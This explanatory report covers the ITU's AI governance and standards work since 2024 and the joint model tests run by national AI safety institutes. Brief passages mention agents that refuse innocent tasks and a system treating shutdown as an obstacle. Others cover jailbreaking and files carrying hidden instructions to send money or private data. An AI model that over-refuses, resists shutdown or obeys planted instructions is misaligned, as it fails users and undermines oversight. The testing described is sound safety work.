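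Participants then talked at 20 tables of ten. The ITU mixed ministers and regulators with UN staff, company executives, academics and campaigners, and tried to balance regions and sexes. Each table had an expert adviser and a note-taker, and took one of three themes:

- what rules existed and how they would develop
- how to put them into practice
- how to ensure inclusion and trust

People wrote down points worth keeping on about 150 cards, which the ITU worked into its report.

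The organisers also polled participants at the start and end of the morning to see whether their opinions had changed. Participants said how far they agreed with ten statements, five about AI in general and five about governing it. The ITU published the answers as charts and drew no conclusions from them.

Many of the tables' proposals were too general to disagree with, such as balancing risks and opportunities. Others were specific:

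- an international AI governance agency, with an advisory board of experts and citizens
- an AI safety institute that would enforce standards for safety and transparency
- independent bodies to certify models
- standard reports on the use of computing power, with cloud companies monitoring it in real time
- legal liability for harm, and encouragement for whistleblowers
- a tax on computing power, to push businesses towards inclusive and trustworthy AI

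An institute with powers of enforcement would have had far more power than the British and American ones, which tested models but could not order a company to do anything. The ITU did not report how many tables supported each idea, and nobody voted on them. Because of the rule on anonymity, outsiders cannot tell whether the international agency was proposed by a minister or by an academic with no power to create one.

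Participants also disagreed about the need for it. Emma Theofelus, Namibia's information and communication minister, was one of three ministers who summarised the morning for the public session. She said governments did not necessarily need new institutions and could build on those they had. She was more concerned about overlap between existing efforts. The ITU's incomplete list contained 29 multilateral initiatives on AI.

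### Officials on their own rules

Officials from China, the United States, the European Commission, Japan, South Korea and the Council of Europe then appeared together on a 45-minute public panel. China had signed none of the three government texts from the Seoul summit the week before, so it was useful to have a Chinese vice minister on stage with a US assistant secretary. The two made no joint proposal there.

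Shan Zhongde, of China's industry and information technology ministry, described domestic work on AI ethics and on standards for individual sectors, including finance, health and transport. Alan Davidson, of the US Commerce Department, outlined American companies' voluntary commitments, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the new US AI safety institute. Juha Heikkilä, of the European Commission, explained that under the EU's AI Act, designated bodies in each country would check high-risk systems before anyone could sell them.

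Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who chaired the Council of Europe's committee on AI, argued for regulating AI by its use. He compared AI to the engine. Governments have rules for drivers, for roads and for protecting people whom vehicles might harm, and these rules depend on what the engine is doing. The Council's new treaty similarly applies existing human rights protections wherever someone uses AI.

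Regulating AI by its use works well for a program such as one that screens job applicants, because a regulator knows what the program is for and whom it could harm. This is harder with a frontier model, which millions of people may use for purposes the developer did not foresee. The Seoul commitments focus on the model itself, which companies are supposed to test before anyone outside the company uses it. The ITU's account of the panel does not suggest that the officials discussed this difference.

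Only Dohyun Kang, South Korea's vice minister for science, raised the results of the Seoul summit. He stressed testing and measuring AI safety and cooperating on safety standards. Hiroshi Yoshida of Japan said that countries' rules should be compatible without every country having to take the same action.

Officials from three governments discussed AI safety institutes on a later panel. Theofelus disliked the name because it "already presumes that there's some threat". She thought a country with few resources might do better to give the work to an existing body. Niraj Verma, of India's telecommunications department, liked the idea because an institute could give India's many start-ups guidelines to follow. Mercedes Aramendia, who headed Uruguay's communications regulator, was mainly interested in how standards could help people who write rules.

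These governments were worried about more immediate problems than loss of control. Theofelus spoke of 2.7 million cyberattacks on Namibia, many of them on its financial sector. Verma said that India had disconnected six million SIM cards in three or four months because of cyberattacks. Zunaid Ahmed Palak, a minister from Bangladesh, described a fake photograph of the aftermath of a cyclone and warned that such images could endanger public safety. Namibia, Uruguay and Bangladesh had not signed the Bletchley Declaration and had had little chance to raise these concerns in the summit series. Their concerns overlapped with Bletchley's, which included cybersecurity and disinformation, but they were asking for help with problems they already had.

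### Half an hour on safety and risk

The safety panel disagreed mainly about whether developers should have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that a manufacturer cannot sell an aircraft without a certificate of airworthiness, or a medicine without extensive clinical trials. He admitted that AI would be harder to certify, because even its developers cannot see how a large model reaches its answers. But he argued that a safety failure can destroy a whole industry. In his view, the Chernobyl disaster had "ended up wiping out the global nuclear industry", despite all the effort that had gone into safety.

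Lane Dilg, head of strategic partnerships at OpenAI, said that her company treated innovation and safety as inseparable and released models in stages, learning from each release before the next. She also mentioned its work on evaluations, its new safety and security committee, and its use of C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a record of origin to a digital file. Releasing models in stages can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. It also exposes the public to a model while the company is still learning about it, which the rules for aircraft and medicines are meant to prevent.

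Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence and a US science envoy for AI, said testing could not yet settle whether a model is safe. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer proves little. She called red-teaming "an inexact science" and said nobody knew how many testers were enough or when they had finished. She also wanted people to look beyond the model, because institutions and regulation provide some of the protection. Hakim Hacid, of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, said a safe system has to match human values, which are hard to define, and asked for patience.

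Russell came closest to addressing the loss-of-control risk that Bletchley's signatories had described. He argued that people cannot specify an AI system's objectives completely and correctly, and that training language models to imitate humans was worse still. He has worked on an alternative called assistance games, in which the system does not know exactly what people want and must learn it. A system that is certain of its goal may treat being switched off as an obstacle, while an uncertain one has a reason to allow it, because a person's wish to switch it off can be a sign that it has misunderstood the goal. Russell was "cautiously optimistic" but thought the work was in a race with the development of human-level AI. He wanted companies to do far more of the research, since the resources of universities and governments were tiny by comparison.

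OpenAI and the Technology Innovation Institute had signed the Seoul commitments eight days earlier. In the ITU's account, neither Dilg nor Hacid discussed them. Nobody asked what level of risk their organisations would refuse to accept, which was a missed opportunity.

### Rules without the tools to enforce them

The experts who helped with the briefing notes said that governments were writing rules that nobody had the tools to check, so technology was lagging behind law as well as law behind technology. The table summarises the gaps listed in ITU's *AI Governance Day* report.

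| Area | What a regulator might require | Technology in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fair treatment, privacy, and telling people whether their data trained a model | No clear way to define and build in fairness; no full protection of privacy in large language models; users could hardly find out about their data |
| Computing power | Reports of large training runs | Only early methods for checking whether someone was training a large model |
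| Model | Evaluations for safety and reliability; protection of model weights | No comprehensive and reliable evaluations; weights hard to protect from theft |
| Use | Limits on what a model produces; identification of AI-generated content | Limits that users could get around; detection difficult, especially without a watermark |

The list draws on research by Reuel and three colleagues, who compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical methods then available. In an example from the think tank interface, where one of them worked, the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order both required developers to evaluate their most capable models for severe dangers, but no evaluation existed for a wide range of those dangers.

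The same gap affects the Seoul commitments. A company that promises to track how close its model is to a threshold cannot do so if it has no way to test for the danger. The participants in Geneva could not have closed the gap by agreeing on better principles, because closing it required research. The tables' call for more spending on AI safety research was therefore probably among their more practical suggestions.

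The notes focus mostly on computing power, often called compute, because governments can detect and measure it. Training a leading model takes months on specialised chips, in data centres that use large amounts of electricity. Data and algorithms are much harder to count. Many specialists therefore favoured regulating through cloud companies, which rent out computing power. These companies could protect AI systems from theft, keep records, check what their customers were doing, and cut off those who broke the rules.

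This would mainly help with the largest models, because people can train small ones on ordinary hardware that no cloud company sees. It would also require cooperation between countries, because developers could otherwise move to wherever oversight was weakest.

States might use the same method to reassure one another. Each would show that nearly all its AI computing power had gone to permitted work, leaving too little for prohibited work. Suppose a country with 100,000 AI chips has agreed not to do a training run that would take 50,000 chips three months. If it can account for 98,000 of its chips, the other 2,000 would need more than six years to complete that run. The country would not have to reveal what its companies were building if privacy-protecting software could confirm the type of work without exposing the data.

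This is difficult for two reasons. An inspector must know that the country has only 100,000 chips, with none hidden elsewhere. The inspector must also tell training apart from the everyday running of finished models, which takes up most AI computing power, and the notes described methods for telling them apart as being at an early stage.

These pages gave ministers from countries with no AI industry a clear introduction to ideas that had mostly circulated among specialists, but they contained no binding commitments. The ITU added a disclaimer that the report's opinions did not necessarily reflect its own views or those of its members.

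### Did 85% of countries have no AI rules?

The statistic the ITU repeated most often came from a survey of its 193 member states. According to the foreword of its *AI Governance Day* report, 85% of the states that responded had not yet established AI regulations. In the summit snapshot, this became the much larger claim that 85% of all member states had not.

The survey was almost certainly the one the ITU launched with its letter *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Survey* (2023), sent to members on 21 September 2023 with answers due by 13 October. The snapshot dates the survey to early 2024, but Bogdan-Martin called it a "landscaping survey" in her speech, and the ITU's report to its Council describes no other. By 6 May 2024, 69 states had answered. Twelve were developed countries and 57 were developing ones, including ten of the least developed.

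If the figure of 85% refers to those 69 replies, it means about 59 countries. The snapshot's version would mean 164. Another 124 countries had not answered, so the true share of members without AI rules could have been anywhere from 31%, if all 124 had rules, to 95%, if none did.

The 69 may not have been typical either. A government with no AI policy might have ignored the letter because it had nothing to report, or answered promptly because it hoped for help. The question is also unclear, since the foreword refers only to regulations while Bogdan-Martin spoke of "regulations or policies". This matters because many countries have a national AI strategy but no law.

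Reinhard Scholl, the summit's programme chair, wrote in *Key findings on the state of global AI Governance* (2024) that most countries did not yet have AI legislation. This is likely correct, but the survey does not prove it. The ITU began a follow-up in November 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Survey 2025* (2025).

### What the ITU announced

The most important announcement was that the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had agreed to work together on standards for AI watermarking, for showing where media came from, and for detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings. An AI watermark is a signal, often invisible, that a system adds to its output so that software can recognise that output later.

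China already required clear labels on AI-generated content, and the EU was writing watermarking into its AI Act. But each technology company had its own method, and the methods were incompatible, as the ITU told its Council on 6 June (ITU, 2024). A newspaper that wanted to check a photograph might need a separate detector for every company's system, and would have to trust each one. With a common standard, one detector could work for every system.

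The three organisations set up a forum for sharing knowledge and finding gaps in existing standards. ITU engineers were already writing a standard for authenticating multimedia, but it was not finished. Once finished, it would help with disinformation only where the maker of the AI system applies the watermark and nobody removes it. It would not address biological weapons or loss of control.

The choice of subject suited the ITU, which has long worked with ISO and IEC on video. At the public session on standards, the head of ISO, Sergio Mujica, recalled that the three had won an Emmy award for a video compression method. Seizo Onoe, who directed the ITU's standards bureau, said that regulations can set rules, while technical standards supply practical tools for upholding them. Mujica also mentioned the more basic work of agreeing on definitions, saying that people don't always mean the same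 thing by "advanced AI" and "risk".

Bogdan-Martin told participants that the ITU had more than 200 AI standards. That figure included just over 100 published standards and another 120 in development. Many dealt with running telecommunications networks, saving energy or measuring service quality. Some covered evaluating machine-learning models, but the ITU did not present any as a test for the severe risks discussed at Seoul.

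The summit's other announcements concerned the spread of AI more than its safety. The AI for Good Impact Initiative, with more than $2 million in financial commitments, was meant to connect developers with organisations that had problems to solve, and to fund promising projects. It also sought donations of computing power and data, particularly data from poorer countries.

The ITU had also started on a way of measuring whether a country or industry is ready to use AI. For ITU's *AI Ready* (2024), researchers studied 16 cases in fields such as farming, transport and health, and identified seven factors that mattered:

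- open data
- access to research
- the infrastructure to put AI to use
- support from the people involved, built through standards
- a community of open-source developers
- trial projects for collecting data and checking models
- storage and computing power

A country could do well on all seven and still have no way to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The ITU published a second edition, *AI Ready*, in January 2026.

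Finally, the ITU published its yearly survey of AI projects across the UN. It counted 396 projects from 47 UN bodies, about twice as many as a year earlier, covering all 17 development goals. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) gives 729 for the following year. The survey helps agencies avoid duplicating one another's work, one of Theofelus's concerns, but the count does not show whether any of the projects succeeded.

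### More countries, but no agreement

The ITU's published accounts contain no declaration, list of signatories or promise by any government. AI Governance Day did not reach the first of the five degrees of cooperation, which run from common wording to binding rules. The Geneva meeting had people from far more countries than the Seoul summit, but it produced nothing comparable to the ministerial statement issued in Seoul the week before.

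The ITU did not aim to produce a declaration. Bogdan-Martin described the day as a first step and said that good governance starts with listening. This approach was reasonable for governments that were only beginning to think about AI, and a text acceptable to so many countries would have taken months to negotiate and might have said very little. The larger attendance could also matter later, because a watermarking standard or a system for tracking computing power works better the more countries adopt it. But listening alone does not change what developers do, and the ITU set no deadline for governments to respond to the tables' proposals and left no record of which governments favoured any of them.

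Governments negotiated over AI in the ITU Council the following month. China's representative reported a compromise on the need for a "member-driven mechanism" to deal with AI in the agency's work, according to an ITU record of the meeting. The negotiation covered how member states should direct the ITU's own activities and did not address what companies should do with frontier models.

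## What has come of the ITU's work since 2024?

The ITU's most important announcement in 2024 was joint work on watermarks, deepfake detection and ways of showing where media came from. Two years later this had produced useful surveys of other organisations' standards, but ITU members were still revising their own guidelines on watermarking. They had finished several standards for testing how well AI models perform, but none tests for the severe risks that governments described at Seoul. The AI for Good summit has grown and now hosts a commission of heads of state and company executives, mainly concerned with access to AI.

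### How an ITU standard comes about

The ITU's members, which include companies and universities as well as governments, write its standards, called Recommendations. According to the ITU's *Standards development*, a member starts by sending a written proposal to a study group, which covers a field such as security or multimedia. In January 2025, for example, China Telecommunications Corporation, Zhejiang Lab and Zhejiang University submitted a *Proposed new work item* on judging services that detect fake video. If the group takes up a proposal, specialists from interested members draft the text together. Members that send drafts and engineers therefore have the most say over the text.

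Most finished drafts then go through a fast track that the ITU introduced in 2001. The ITU's *Standards approval* describes the steps:

1. The study group agrees that the draft is mature enough, which the ITU calls giving consent.
2. The ITU posts the draft online and members have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises anything beyond small corrections, the draft becomes a standard.
3. If members do raise problems, experts revise the text and usually give everyone another three weeks to comment.
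4. If problems remain, the study group debates the text at its next meeting.

Companies can object during both comment periods, but only governments' objections count in the final decision. Under the rules in the ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023), the meeting should aim for a decision that nobody opposes, but a text still passes if only one government present opposes it. Two governments, however small, can therefore stop a standard together. A single government can also move a text to a slower track by declaring that it has policy or regulatory implications. These objections sometimes succeed. In June 2026 the ITU study group on security approved ten texts on the slower track and did not approve an eleventh.

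The ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), a standard for testing general-purpose AI models, went through the fast track in 51 days, from consent on 24 January 2025 to final approval. The ITU estimates that approval takes two months on average, compared with about four years until the mid-1990s. Neither figure includes the time members spend writing the draft.

Like other technical standards, a Recommendation is voluntary until a country writes it into law, according to the ITU. This seems appropriate for texts that can pass because no one objected within four weeks. Companies generally comply anyway because, the ITU says, its standards let telecommunication networks connect with one another. If a phone company ignores them, its customers may be unable to call people on other networks.

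AI developers have much less reason to comply. A chatbot works equally well whether or not its developer has tested it as the ITU recommends. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Philippe Metzger, head of the IEC, says that following international standards gives a company credibility and access to markets, and makes it easier to finance. These benefits depend on customers, investors or regulators asking for the standard.

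### Watermarks and signed video

The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration, the forum that the ITU, ISO and IEC announced in 2024, grew out of a workshop at that year's summit, according to the ITU. Its other participants include technology companies, the human rights group Witness, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the industry coalition C2PA. One of its tasks, under the ITU's *Terms of reference for AI and multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*, is to map existing standards, but it does not approve standards itself.

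The collaboration published two papers at the 2025 summit. One, by World Standards Cooperation (2025), the partnership of the three organisations, explains to regulators how they might prevent, detect and respond to misleading synthetic media. The other describes 34 standards and related documents and sorts most of them into five groups: records of a file's origin, ways of establishing trust, identification codes, statements of rights, and watermarking. It is available in a bilingual edition as the Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*.

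The count of 34 overstates how many standards the field had. The list includes a 2012 review of watermarking for medical images, which is not a standard, and robots.txt, a simple file that website owners use to ask web crawlers to stay away from certain pages. Many other entries were unfinished. But the paper gave companies and governments one place to look, and it showed that much of the completed work came from outside the ITU. The table gives a selection, with later developments added.

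| Standard | Maker | Purpose | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | C2PA | Attaches a record of a file's origin and edits | Published |
| JPEG Trust, part 1 | ISO and IEC | Helps users decide how far to trust an image | Published, 2025 |
| IEEE 3361 | IEEE, an engineers' association | Tests how well a watermark survives | Published, August 2025 |
| Media Signing Add-on | ONVIF, a security-camera industry group | Shows whether anyone has altered surveillance video | Release candidate, August 2026 |
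| X.2210 | ITU | Guides organisations in using watermarks | In revision, June 2026 |
| H.MMAuth | ITU | Lets viewers check who issued a video and whether it has changed | Under study, September 2026 |
| H.VADS | ITU | Sets criteria for services that detect fake video | In progress, 2025 |

X.2210 shows that the work is still far from what the ITU hoped for in 2024, when it complained that each company's watermark needed its own detector. Members had registered the project two months before that year's summit, according to the ITU's *Implementation guidelines for digital watermarking*. Its listed supporters are Alibaba, Ant Group and China Mobile. Alibaba submitted the *Draft new Recommendation ITU-T X.ig-dw* (2025), which the study group considered that December and judged ready for the slower approval track. However, the ITU's *6th Revised baseline text for X.2210 (ex X.ig-dw)* (2026) went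 through two more revisions in the first week of June.

X.2210 is a guide to setting goals and choosing a watermarking method. Even once it is finished, two companies could both follow it and still use incompatible watermarks, so a newspaper would not have one detector that works on every company's images. The guide's typical uses include tracing leaked data and protecting live video, which matter to a large internet company but have little to do with recognising deepfakes.

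H.MMAuth instead helps honest publishers to identify their own material. According to the ITU's *Framework for authentication of multimedia content* (2024), the publisher's software calculates a short code, called a hash, from part of the video file and signs it with a secret key. The viewer's software calculates the hash again and checks it against the signature, using a public key from a trusted third party. If someone has altered that part of the video, the check fails. This would work without any help from AI developers. But it only shows that a video is unchanged since a particular publisher signed it, not that the events in it happened, and it can't verify the many videos that nobody has signed. Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute, is the only supporter listed.

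The use of these standards is harder to trace than their publication. OpenAI told the 2024 summit that it used C2PA's standard. IEEE (2025) and ONVIF (2026) have since published their own specifications, and ONVIF's is for an industry with an obvious need for one, since police and courts rely on its cameras. In *Building trust in AI-generated media*, the collaboration's chair, Alessandra Sala, announced an updated technical paper and a new survey of laws in July 2026. Sala also described a student research programme and called for deepfake laws to include media literacy, but named no company that had adopted a standard because of the collaboration.

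### AI for Good in 2025 and 2026

The AI for Good summit and a neighbouring UN conference on digital development together drew more than 11,000 people from 169 countries in 2025, according to ITU (2025), and more than 12,000 from 177 countries in 2026, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). These totals cover both events, so they can't be compared directly with the 5,000 people who attended the summit in 2024.

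In 2025 the AI Governance Day became an AI Governance Dialogue. Officials from the United Arab Emirates and France chaired it and wrote a summary calling for AI that combines innovation, inclusion and sustainability, according to ITEdgeNews (2025). Few governments would object to those aims, and the summary doesn't commit any government to them. The dialogue's more lasting product was *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Outside researchers did much of the work behind it. The ITU credits Robert Trager's team at Oxford with helping to plan the dialogue, and Sumaya Nur Adan with leading the drafting of its white paper on governance trends.

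The ITU, ISO and IEC also opened a shared database of AI standards in 2025. It includes standards from IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical rules. The database makes it easier to notice when two organisations are writing competing standards, though it will not stop them from doing so.

By July 2026 governments had another place to discuss AI rules, the UN's Global Dialogue, which met in the same conference centre just before the summit. The summit paid more attention to AI agents than before. There the ITU announced a focus group on how people and systems can verify an agent's identity and trust its behaviour. CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* lists security benchmarks and continuous assessment of agents among the group's tasks, and gives November 2026 as the date of its first meeting.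 The group reports to the ITU's security study group, so any standard is still some time away.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026, and it first met six days later, during the summit. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. The other members, about 44 in all, include the leaders of Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore and the heads of several UN agencies, according to Tanner and colleagues. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google are also members. The US and Chinese governments are not represented, though the Chinese equipment maker ZTE is.

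The commission's mandate is to widen access to AI, build trust and help the 2.2 billion people who remain offline, not to address severe risks. It could in principle ask hard questions about those risks, since two frontier developers are members, but it cannot make rules. The ITU modelled it on the Broadband Commission, which it founded with UNESCO in 2010. Stokel-Walker notes that after 15 years of that body's advocacy, a quarter of the world's population is still not connected. This suggests that prominent members cannot achieve much unless somebody pays for the work, though it does not prove that the earlier commission failed, since far more people might be offline without it.

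### Do any ITU standards bear on frontier safety?

The ITU's most relevant standards are for testing foundation models, which are general-purpose models that companies adapt for many uses. The 2025 standard F.748.44 covers understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, according to the ITU. Testers give a model questions of varying difficulty and score the answers with software or by hand. A second standard, F.748.77, was approved in December 2025 and sets out the general procedure, in which testers decide what they need to know, prepare the data, run the tests, analyse the results and perhaps publish them. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* adds that this standard covers security, including how well a model withstands inputs meant to make it fail.

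That last part is relevant to frontier safety, because a model's safeguards are of little use if a cleverly worded request can get around them. The rest of the work has a different purpose. The ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* presents these standards as a way to help industry test and select products, and related drafts include measures such as how quickly a model starts to answer. A model that answers difficult biology questions correctly would do well on a test of knowledge, but someone testing for severe risks might treat some of the same answers as a warning.

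A company could therefore follow both standards and still not know whether its model can help a novice make a biological weapon or can escape human oversight. The ITU's procedure could accommodate tests for those dangers, but its members would have to write them. Another draft, on security requirements for AI systems, was awaiting approval after the security group's June meeting, according to ITU (2026). It might help developers protect their systems from attack, which is one of the Seoul commitments, but security requirements do not measure what a model can do.

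CAICT, a Chinese state-backed institute, wants to build on the existing tests. At the 2026 summit it launched an initiative that asks organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and evaluation capacity. F.748.44 is the basis for a testing system that its backers describe as global public infrastructure. The idea has some merit, since many countries cannot test models themselves. Experts at a dialogue that Tanner and colleagues organised two weeks later generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators besides the AI safety institutes. But the test questions largely determine which models look capable and safe, so other governments would want a say in choosing them before they relied on the results.

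### Criticisms and replies

Civil-society groups objected to the membership of the Global Commission. In an open letter to Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's head, they argued that governments and companies should not shape AI governance alone. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people hear about harm first. Giulio Coppi, of the digital rights group Access Now, complained that the summit had "spent the week listening to what the industry say 'good' means". Bogdan-Martin argued for the commission by saying that no organisation can put AI at everyone's service by itself, according to IT-Online. That reasoning supports including the letter's signatories as much as it supports including companies.

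The summit also resembles a trade fair. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a huge hall of vendors selling robotic dogs and networking equipment, with celebrities on hand. The leaders of the American frontier labs stayed away, while a very large Chinese delegation promoted free Chinese models to ministers from Africa and Asia. This undermines the ITU's claim to be neutral ground, but less than it might seem, because officials from Tanzania and Cameroon did not simply accept the sales pitch. The Tanzanian official was planning a national system that could use either American or Chinese models, and the Cameroonian official was running a small model on IBM equipment.

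Chinese influence is probably greater in the study groups, where companies such as Alibaba supply the drafts. Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American company Broadcom and chairs the security group, blamed Western executives for no longer knowing what the ITU is and said their Chinese counterparts had planned and organised. Any member can contribute, so Western companies could reduce this imbalance by sending more engineers. Poorer countries have less choice. They can oppose a text at a meeting like anyone else, but writing a draft is much harder.

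The ITU has done little about severe risks, as critics of its emphasis on development rightly say, but its members have other urgent needs. Only 32 countries have data centres specialised for AI, according to the ITU's *AI for Good 2026*. A government without one may reasonably care more about getting access to AI than about how developers in California test new models.

The ITU's work also overlaps with that of ISO and IEC. The two published a report on trustworthy AI in 2020, five years before F.748.44, and by 2025 ISO was also preparing a standard for content credentials. The ITU does try to coordinate. It lists their joint AI committee and IEEE as contacts for F.748.77, and it writes some video standards with ISO and IEC. But Anja Kaspersen of IEEE told the 2026 summit that "the fragments exist" but nothing connects them across countries.

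The ITU's broader defence is that little else is possible. Tomas Lamanauskas, its deputy head at the time of the summit, said that binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of its standards bureau, called standards the most practical place to start. This is a fair argument for writing standards. ITU members agreed quickly on how to test a model in F.748.44, but they have not yet done the same for the dangers that worried governments at Bletchley and Seoul.

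## What do national AI safety institutes do together?

National AI safety institutes mostly work together on testing methods for AI models, and hardly at all on deciding which models are safe enough to release. Nine countries and the EU belong to an international network of such bodies, launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have run three joint tests and agreed on guidance for the simpler kinds of evaluation. The tests showed that competent teams can get clearly different results from the same model, which is a problem for any government that wants to base a rule on a test score.

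### How an institute gets a model to test

Institutes test models and advise their governments. Most institutes have no power over companies, although the EU's member, the AI Office, also helps enforce the AI Act.

If a developer has published a model's weights, an institute can download the model and test it without asking anyone. If the developer only sells access, the institute can use the model as any customer would, but only after its release. To test a model before release, the institute needs the developer's agreement. Early testing is especially valuable because the developer can fix faults before the public is exposed to them. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) adds that access does not guarantee useful results.

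### The Network's members and purpose

Governments agreed in Seoul to aim for a network of institutes. On 21 November 2024, bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024). The founders included Kenya but not Germany or Italy, which had both backed the Seoul text. The network had the same ten members in July 2026.

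The founders wanted the institutes to share a technical understanding of the risks and to use testing practices that work across borders. Otherwise, ten institutes might test the same model and be unable to use each other's results. The institutes also have different strengths. Kenya's, for example, has Kiswahili speakers who can tell whether a model's safeguards work in that language.

Members planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and involving countries at every level of development. They qualified each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no institute has to share any particular result. The founders' statement includes no common budget, and members' own staff do the joint work.

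In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. Governments also described its purpose differently. The founders had written of minimising harm, but Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, now said the mission was "to make trust the foundation of progress", and his government stressed that trust helps people adopt AI. The technical work changed less than the name, because members had focused on testing methods from the start.

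### Three joint tests

| Date | Institutes | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | All members except the United States | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards against five kinds of harm, in ten languages |
| Results published July 2025 | All members except the United States | Two agents for fraud and data leaks; two other models for hacking; none named | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |

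The United States led the first exercise with the United Kingdom and Singapore but is not listed as a participant in the other two. However, testers in the third exercise used hacking tasks that the US institute had adapted.

### One model, three scores

The first exercise shows most clearly how much the details of a test matter. The three teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released with open weights, on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The teams knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for a modern model, but used them anyway because they wanted to compare their own methods (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

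On the maths benchmark, all three teams showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the American team measured 96.4% accuracy, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%.

The teams shared their code and read the model's answers to find out why. The gap came from the limit on how much text the model could write and from how the software picked out its final answer. A model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it gives an answer. Or it may write "18 dollars" where the software expects "18". Either way, the software counts the problem as wrong even though the model can solve it. After the teams corrected the settings, Singapore's score for the same model rose by 6.3 percentage points to 96.2%.

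Results on the reading benchmark were harder to reconcile because no team had made a mistake; the teams had deliberately written different prompts. The benchmark includes questions that the passage does not answer, to test whether a model will make up an answer.

| Team | Solved examples shown | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
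| United States | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The British and American teams reported margins of error below half a point, so chance does not explain the gap between them. The scoring method helps to show how a prompt can matter so much. The score, called F1, combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

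F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer is "two days" and the model writes "about two days later". The answer contains both correct words, so recall is 1, but only two of its four words match, so precision is 0.5. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. The model's reading of the passage was correct, but its answer lost a third of the mark. An instruction to answer in as few words as possible would recover that third. A better prompt can therefore raise a score by improving the model's reasoning or just by specifying the expected format.

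The right score depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester checking for a dangerous ability should work hard on the prompts, because a determined attacker would do the same. Plain instructions might be more useful for learning how well the model serves ordinary customers. The institutes found that a range of scores from different approaches described the model more fully than a single score.

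Only the American team ran the benchmark in 14 languages. The model did far better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team's worked examples were all in English, which may have made the test harder in the other languages.

### Translation, and who marks the answers

In the second exercise, Singapore's institute led tests of whether models' safeguards hold in different languages. The teams used 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. They translated all or some of the prompts into nine languages besides English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human markers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly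 weaker in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where they were weaker in English.

Some of the prompts did not work as intended in another country. One, meant to test misuse, involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese responses with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind, pointed out that the poem's Canadian copyright had expired at the start of 2016. A model that helped with the request might therefore break no law in Canada, a problem that accurate translation could not solve.

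The teams also had a third AI model mark the responses, since human marking is slow. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15% of Telugu ones. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether they could DNA test it. The model being tested gave practical advice and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI marker accepted this response because it contained a warning, but the human marker rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. Vij and colleagues concluded that AI marking is a useful starting point but still needs human oversight.

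The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. The members published its results when they met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the part on fraud and data leaks, in which agents attempted 156 tasks in each language using simulated tools. Some requests were openly harmful. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger.

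*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the larger agent passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%. The pass rate reflects competence as well as safety, because an agent failed if it did something harmful, if it refused an innocent request, and sometimes if it could not work the tools. In the English tests, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

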